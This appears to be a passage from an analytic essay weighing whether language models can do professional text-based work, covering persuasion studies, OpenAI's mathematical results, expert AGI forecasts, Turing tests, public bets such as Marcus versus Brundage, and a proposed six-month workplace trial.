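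Prizes that allow AI give clearer evidence of what the person and the model each contributed. Yu reports in *Award-Winning AI Literature* that 491 of the 2,107 entries for Japan's 2026 Hoshi Shinichi award were partly AI-made, and that three of the four winners in the general division had used AI. One had apparently used it only to name a fictional disease. Another rewrote the model's text extensively, and the third described the work as closer to choosing than to writing. The last two supplied much of the judgement themselves, so these wins don't show that a model could have won alone.

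Opinions of the newest models were just as divided in November. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called Google's Gemini Neon "great at writing". The journalist Kelsey Piper said it was very hard to get good prose from any model, though she thought Astra was easily the best. Mowshowitz quoted them both in a newsletter and added that AIs "remain remarkably bad" at writing.

Piper also gave models the beginning of a scene from an obscure detective novel and found that they wrote better when she asked them to predict what came next than when she asked them to write it. The experiment was informal, but its result fits what Yue and colleagues found in mathematics. Part of the problem may be that models learn to write decent prose in pretraining and then produce it less often because later training rewards a different style. If so, better prose may depend on a better way to grade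 it, with no new component needed.

Persuasion is the best evidence that models can do well at text-based tasks even when no program can check the answer. Hackenburg and colleagues report in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026) that AI systems changed people's minds more effectively than debate champions and were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations of real money.

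However, persuasion is easier to measure than most work of this kind. Researchers can ask people for their opinions before and after a conversation, or count the money they give. A developer could use the same measurements to train a model. But they don't show whether an argument is true or good for the person who hears it. A financial adviser, for example, has to give correct advice as well as persuade her client.

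### Whether skill in mathematics carries over

OpenAI's release of hundreds of mathematical results on 6 October made this a question about AI in general. The next day, Marcus (2026) wrote in *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop* that the new system might be a real step towards AGI, or might just be clever use of Lean and artificial training data "in a verifiable domain with no generality whatsoever". He said OpenAI had revealed too little about its methods for anyone to tell which.

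Leech, Fraser and Grietzer's *On mass-produced math* (2026) reported that OpenAI had tried about 4,000 problems and claimed full or partial results on 372, of which 42 per cent came with a complete Lean proof. So the model apparently solved many problems without a full automatic check of its final answer. But OpenAI had published the prompts for only ten of the proofs, and the training methods remained secret. The three proofs that OpenAI had withdrawn by then all lacked a Lean version, according to Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI*.

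Success in mathematics will probably carry over only partly to work that no program can check. An OpenAI model disproved a conjecture of Erdős in May. In *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic's latest headlines*, Marcus quotes the mathematician Thomas Bloom, who credited the model's wide technical knowledge and its patience with approaches that people would have dismissed. Patience works well in mathematics because a correct proof is recognisable once found. A model can draft a thousand marketing plans just as patiently, but it then has to choose one without a comparable test of which is best.

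OpenAI's researchers have long aimed for methods that work more widely. When one of their models reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, they said its proofs ran to several pages and were hard to verify, so they had needed to go beyond clear-cut rewards (*Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*). Alex Wei, one of them, told Scientific American that they hoped the same methods would apply outside mathematics, but also that readers agree much more easily about a proof than about a poem. The olympiad result therefore shows that training can succeed when work is difficult to mark, but doesn't establish that it can when competent markers disagree.

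The mathematical papers are a rough test, because a program can check a proof but can't check whether the text explains it well. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* describes recent AI papers as almost impenetrable to people. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations didn't correspond to the paper it accompanied, although Hansen thinks the Lean version does solve the problem. Anthropic did use Claude to cut the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis from 17.4 million lines to 76,000, according to Mowshowitz, but a program can check the shorter proof and count its lines.

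This pattern fits Marcus's second suggestion, but developers may not have tried hard to get better papers. *Slopocalypse*, an angry blog post about the October release, complains that the collection was a mess and asks why nobody at OpenAI had told the model to tidy it up. If nobody did, the mess is poor evidence of what the model could have done.

Rising scores on office work are equally ambiguous. Practice in mathematics and code might make models better at everything, or developers might also have trained them on office work. The best pass rate on Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, which tests professional tasks with verifiable outcomes, is 45.9 per cent, nearly three times the best score on the Remote Labor Index. That difference doesn't show which explanation is right, because the tasks differ and the models are newer.

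To separate the two explanations, a developer could make three versions of one pretrained model. Version A would learn only to follow instructions. Version B would get the same training and then practise mathematics and code with automatic marking. Version C would instead practise office work that professionals had marked, using as much computing power as B. Professionals would then grade all three on kinds of office work that none of them had practised, without knowing which version had produced what. The share of C's improvement that B achieved without any office practice would be

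(B − A) / (C − A),

where each letter stands for the percentage of work that the professionals accepted. Suppose they accepted 20 per cent of A's work and 60 per cent of C's. If they accepted 50 per cent of B's, three quarters of the benefit would have carried over from mathematics and code. If they accepted 22 per cent, only a twentieth would have, and Marcus's suspicion would be close to the truth.

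Outsiders could run this experiment on small public models, but the result might differ for the largest ones, so a leading developer would have to repeat it. Version C would be expensive because its training needs so many professional marks. Comparing only A and B would still show whether any skill carries over, and would need professionals only for the final grading.

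## Expert forecasts and the tests that would settle the question

Until someone runs experiments like that one, many people rely on expert forecasts. One much-quoted figure comes from a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, 76 per cent of respondents thought scaling up existing AI was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.

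This answer distinguishes between the three views less than it seems to, because someone who thinks that language models lack only one component, such as continual learning, should also have answered "unlikely". The study lists gaps of that kind, including long-term planning, continual learning and memory of past events. But more than 60 per cent of respondents thought that human-level reasoning would need to be at least half symbolic, which is closer to Marcus's position. It is hard to know how they would classify a transformer that writes and runs its own programs.

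The sample was also smaller and less varied than the headline figure suggests. AAAI (2025) received 475 responses, 67 per cent of them from academics and 19 per cent from corporate researchers. Respondents chose which topics to answer questions on, and only 31 per cent chose embodied AI, for example. If equally few chose AGI, the 76 per cent would be about 112 people out of 147. The margin of error would then be about 7 points either way, which would still leave a clear majority. The answers also predate the mathematical results of 2026, which is a more serious problem.

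### What the forecasters were asked

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly questions a panel of AI experts and superforecasters, who are people with very good records in forecasting tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the panel's answers from April and May. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that

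- outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks, and
- costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that such a system existed. Assuming this happens, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039 and a 75 per cent chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median year was 2047. Multiplying the experts' chances for each year by 80 per cent gives an overall chance of roughly 20 per cent by 2039 and 40 per cent by 2050, though figures combined from medians may not match any one expert's opinion.

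This definition is much more demanding than the claim about text-based tasks. A system that outperformed 90% of professionals in 299 of 300 occupations would not meet it. So someone could expect language models to match typical professionals on most text-based tasks by 2030 and still answer "2050". The definition is looser in one respect, because any kind of system counts, including the kind LeCun wants to build. We therefore can't use the forecast to judge whether a language model will be enough.

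One of the panel's short-term forecasts has nearly been reached already. When the survey opened on 20 April, the longest 80 per cent time horizon was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added a result for Claude Mythos Preview, which the institute gives as 3.1 hours. More than four fifths of the expected rise had happened in under three weeks. This is a good reason to suspect that the panel's other dates are too late, but it doesn't show by how much.

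Other forecasters use definitions closer to the claim. FutureSearch tracks individual forecasters' predictions of when most purely cognitive labour can be automated at better quality, speed and cost than people offer, though it admits that this definition doesn't fit some of their forecasts well. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) reports slightly shorter timelines, but its original model forecast an AI that a leading company would rather keep for coding than its human software engineers, and coding is only one kind of text-based work.

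### How long a new paradigm would take

If the doubters are right and AGI needs a new paradigm, it may still not be far off. Scott Alexander made this argument in May 2026, in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*. He uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb on which things that have lasted a long time will probably last a long time more. Suppose that a paradigm is t years old and that today is equally likely to fall anywhere in its lifetime. The chance that a successor arrives within the next r years is then

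P = r / (t + r).

The chance is 50 per cent when r equals t and 25 per cent when r equals t/3. Transformers are nine years old, so there would be a 25 per cent chance of an equally important successor within three years. For deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, the corresponding period is a little over five years.

One can test the rule on Alexander's own list of landmarks, which has a 43-year gap between the multi-layer perceptron, an early neural network design, in 1967 and modern deep learning in 2010. Someone who applied the rule every year would have given a 25 per cent chance that the successor would come within a third of the time already elapsed. It did so only for forecasts made from about 1999 on, which is the last quarter of the gap and so matches the 25 per cent. A gap of any length would give the same match, so this result is no evidence that the rule works for transformers.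 The rule gives a reasonable estimate for someone who knows a paradigm's age and nothing else.

Other evidence points in both directions. Alexander expects the successor sooner than the rule implies, because the number of AI researchers has grown enormously and AI will soon speed up their work. But researchers have been looking for alternatives for years, and JEPA, which LeCun described in 2022, still has its best results in the physical world.

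The answer also depends on how big a change is needed. If training for reasoning, which Alexander dates to 2024, counts as a paradigm, the rule gives a 25 per cent chance of another within eight months. If the successor had to be as fundamental as neural networks themselves, which go back to the 1950s, the chance would take more than 20 years to reach 25 per cent. The next paradigm also may not be the one that AGI needs. If only half of new paradigms would supply what is missing, the chance of getting one that does within three years falls from 25 to about 13 per cent. Patel has seen one missing ability replaced by another, which is some reason to take this discount seriously.

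Alexander also claims that progress would resume from wherever language models had stopped. He argues that most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT were spent scaling up, and that companies now have the computing power to scale up a new method quickly. Training for reasoning is a good precedent, since it kept OpenAI's models improving while their pretraining loss hardly changed.

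However, developers could add that training to transformers they already had. They would have to pretrain a new kind of network from scratch, and it might not learn as well from the text that companies have collected. A system of the kind Sutton and Silver want would also need experience, and a company can't use more chips to find out sooner whether a year-long business plan worked. So Alexander's claim is plausible if the successor is a new part for existing models, but much less certain if it replaces them. In that case, text-based work might be automated soon even though the claim about language models was false.

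### What Turing tests measure

Alan Turing proposed in 1950 that a judge exchange typed messages with a person and a machine and try to tell which was which. People often treat five minutes of conversation and 70 per cent correct guesses as his standard for passing. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that these numbers come from a separate prediction he made about machines around the year 2000.

In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2024) gave each judge five minutes to talk with one partner. Judges took GPT-4 for a person 54 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for real people and 22 per cent for ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s. In 2025 the same researchers reported a version in which each judge talked to a person and a model at once. Judges often picked the model as the human, according to PsyPost's *Modern AI is often judged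 to be more human than actual humans*.

The models in those tests chatted in English with Americans, and they passed only with an elaborate prompt that the researchers had written. In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) therefore ran a test in Finnish, where they expected the model to do worse. ChatGPT 5.2 wrote its own instructions for playing a human, and the games had no time limit. In their final verdicts, the judges were right in 17 of the 36 games, wrong in 16 and undecided in 3. Many judges took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human, and those who relied on language were wrong more often than right.

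This is impressive, but it is far from proof that nobody could tell the difference. Thirty-six games are too few to rule out that judges would be right about two thirds of the time in the long run. The games took 30 to 100 minutes, but judges asked only about five questions on average.

Better judges would also detect more models. Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond pass or fail*, showed more than 3,800 people pairs of answers to questions about short stories, one by a person and one by a model, and measured how well judges could tell the two apart on a scale where 0 means guessing. When the model was GPT-5, people scored 0.27 if asked to find the human answer and 0.77 if asked to find the machine's. GPT-5 scored about 2 on both tasks when it was the judge. A simple statistical formula using features such as length, typing errors and punctuation identified the source with 92.5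 per cent accuracy. GPT-5 had passed as human with many people because they missed evidence that was present in the answers.

Passing as human is different from doing a job well. Jones and Bergen found that style and social manner mattered more to their judges than intelligence in the usual sense. A human tax adviser can give bad advice, and a model that gives excellent advice in two seconds would fail a Turing test because of its speed. These tests are more relevant to the parts of a job where clients expect someone who shares their experience. Segersven and Henttonen mention an earlier test among rock climbers, in which a model could use the slang but couldn't talk convincingly about fear.

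### Two bets

A much harder Turing test will decide a bet between the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor. Kurzweil wins if a computer passes before the end of 2029. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) puts the stake at $20,000. Under the rules in *A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002), three judges each interview a computer and three people by text message, spending two hours on each. The computer passes if it convinces at least two judges that it is human and if its median rank for humanness is at least as high as that of two of the three people.

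Two hours is long enough for a judge to teach a candidate an unfamiliar game and see how well it learns. But there are only three judges. If they recognised real people only 67 per cent of the time, as in Jones and Bergen's test, a real person in the computer's place would convince fewer than two of the three about a quarter of the time. Each session has at least three trials, and the general rules don't specify how many the computer has to pass.

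A year ago, in October 2025, forecasters on Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions, expected Kurzweil to win. They put the chance of a yes to *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (Barnett, 2020) at 85 per cent. Their median date for *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (Metaculus, 2022) was 10 May 2029.

The other bet, made in December 2024, is between Marcus and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. Brundage bet that AI would be able to do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* sets the odds at ten to one. Brundage will pay $20,000 to charity if he loses, and Marcus will pay $2,000 if Brundage wins, so the bet makes sense for Brundage only if he is at least 91 per cent sure of winning. A panel of judges will decide, and it may allow about $1 million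 of computing and ten weeks of a person's work for each task. The table shows the evidence as of November 2026.

| Task | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Follow a new film, including plot and jokes | Uncertain, and outside the claim about text because it depends on sight and hearing |
| Answer questions about a new novel | Probably within reach. GPT-5 got full marks for reading and writing |
| Write biographies and obituaries of *New York Times* quality with no invented facts | Uncertain. GPT-5 did badly at avoiding invented facts |
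| Master almost any new video game within hours | Close for small puzzle games, uncertain for others |
| Write persuasive legal briefs with no invented cases | Uncertain. Models that drafted RAND's report in 2025 cited papers that didn't exist |
| Write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-expert | Uncertain. The port of Bun was far longer, but an engineer directed it and the old program served as a specification |
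| Write Pulitzer-quality books | Probably not. Readers dispute even prize-winning short stories that may be AI-written |
| Write Oscar-quality screenplays | Probably not, for similar reasons |
| Make a Nobel-quality discovery with little or no human help | Uncertain. Models have solved open problems in mathematics, but people usually chose the problems and sometimes guided the work |
| Turn published proofs into a form that software can check | Probably within reach. Claude did this for Fermat's Last Theorem, but the bet requires 20 successes out of 20 |

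Marcus wins if AI fails three of the tasks, so rejections of the books, the screenplays and the discovery would be enough even if AI did everything else perfectly. In January 2025, long before the results in mathematics, 54 forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave him an 83 per cent chance of winning.

Neither outcome would settle the claim about text. Brundage could lose even if the claim is true, since typical professionals don't write Pulitzer-quality books, and he could win even if it is false, since none of the tasks requires a system to look after a client for months. The bet is still a good model in one way, because the two sides agreed beforehand on what would count.

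### A trial that would settle it

Benchmarks of professional work mostly use self-contained tasks, and those for continual learning mostly use short series of tasks. A decisive trial would put systems into real jobs. The organisers could recruit 100 employers with remote, text-only jobs, drawn at random from a wide range of occupations. Developers would have to finish their systems, including the harness, before learning which jobs had been drawn. This would prevent them from rebuilding a system for each job and make many of the jobs unfamiliar.

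For six months, each employer would take on the system and three professionals with ordinary experience in the field, all new to the firm. They would get the same documents, tools and feedback, except that the professionals couldn't use AI. The organisers would assign clients at random and keep each client with the same worker, so that remembering a client would be useful. Hiring three people makes the comparison less likely to depend on someone unusually good or bad.

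Other professionals would grade samples of the work without knowing who did it. Zhao and colleagues' results suggest that punctuation and typing errors could reveal which samples came from the system, so an editor should first put everything into the same style. Graders should also guess the source of each piece, because lower marks only from those who guessed correctly might reflect prejudice. Some consequences take longer to appear, so the organisers should check six months later whether the clients have stayed and whether any serious mistakes have been discovered.

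The organisers would also have to record every minute that other people spent explaining, checking or correcting the work, for both the professionals and the system. Suppose a professional costs $50,000 for the six months. If a supervisor who costs $100 an hour helps the system for two hours a day over 120 working days, that help costs $24,000. The system could then use at most $26,000 of computing without costing more than the professional. The organisers could also report how systems did at five times the professional's cost, the limit in the Forecasting Research Institute's definition.

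A system would pass a job if graders accepted its work almost as often as that of the middle professional of the three, say within five percentage points, and if it made serious mistakes no more often. Without that margin, a system exactly as good as a typical professional would often fail by chance. The claim would hold if systems passed most of the jobs, whether the jobs are counted equally or weighted by hours or wages. With 100 jobs, a pass rate of 60 per cent would be uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way. At $100,000 a year each, the 300 professionals would cost $15 million, about 1.5 per cent of what LeCun's company has raised.

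Finally, independent auditors would need to check what type of network each system used, whether its weights changed during the trial, what tools it had, and what kinds of office work the developer had trained it on. Otherwise a pass would show that some machine can do the jobs, but not that a language model with a few added parts can. The organisers should enter several versions of each system, including one that keeps its weights fixed and takes notes and one that updates its weights, and should also admit systems that aren't language models.

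The table lists results that should move people towards each view.

| Disputed point | Towards the sufficiency view | Towards the missing-parts view | Towards the different-system view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning on the job | The version with frozen weights needs as few corrections by the sixth month as the professionals | It levels off, while the version that updates its weights keeps improving | Both level off far below the professionals, and another kind of system doesn't |
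| Unfamiliar work | Systems do almost as well in jobs unlike their training as in familiar ones | They start badly but catch up once they have lasting memory | They remain far worse at unfamiliar jobs for all six months |
| Reliability | Serious mistakes are as rare as the professionals' | They become rare only with a new component for checking work | They multiply as projects get longer, whatever the developers add |
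| Work no program can check | Advice and letters are as good as code and accounts | The gap closes when developers add a better judge of quality | The gap remains even after training on professionals' marks |
| Credit for added parts | An ordinary harness is enough | Removing one general component makes the system fail | Only systems built or trained on other principles pass |

Success would be much more conclusive than failure. The claim is that language models *could* do this work, so if the systems of 2027 failed, supporters could reasonably reply that those of 2029 might pass. The organisers should therefore repeat the trial every year with new jobs. If pass rates rose in familiar jobs but stayed flat in unfamiliar ones for several years, despite more computing power and new components, supporters of the first two views would have to explain why. They would find it even harder to explain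 why a different kind of system passed in jobs where language models kept failing.
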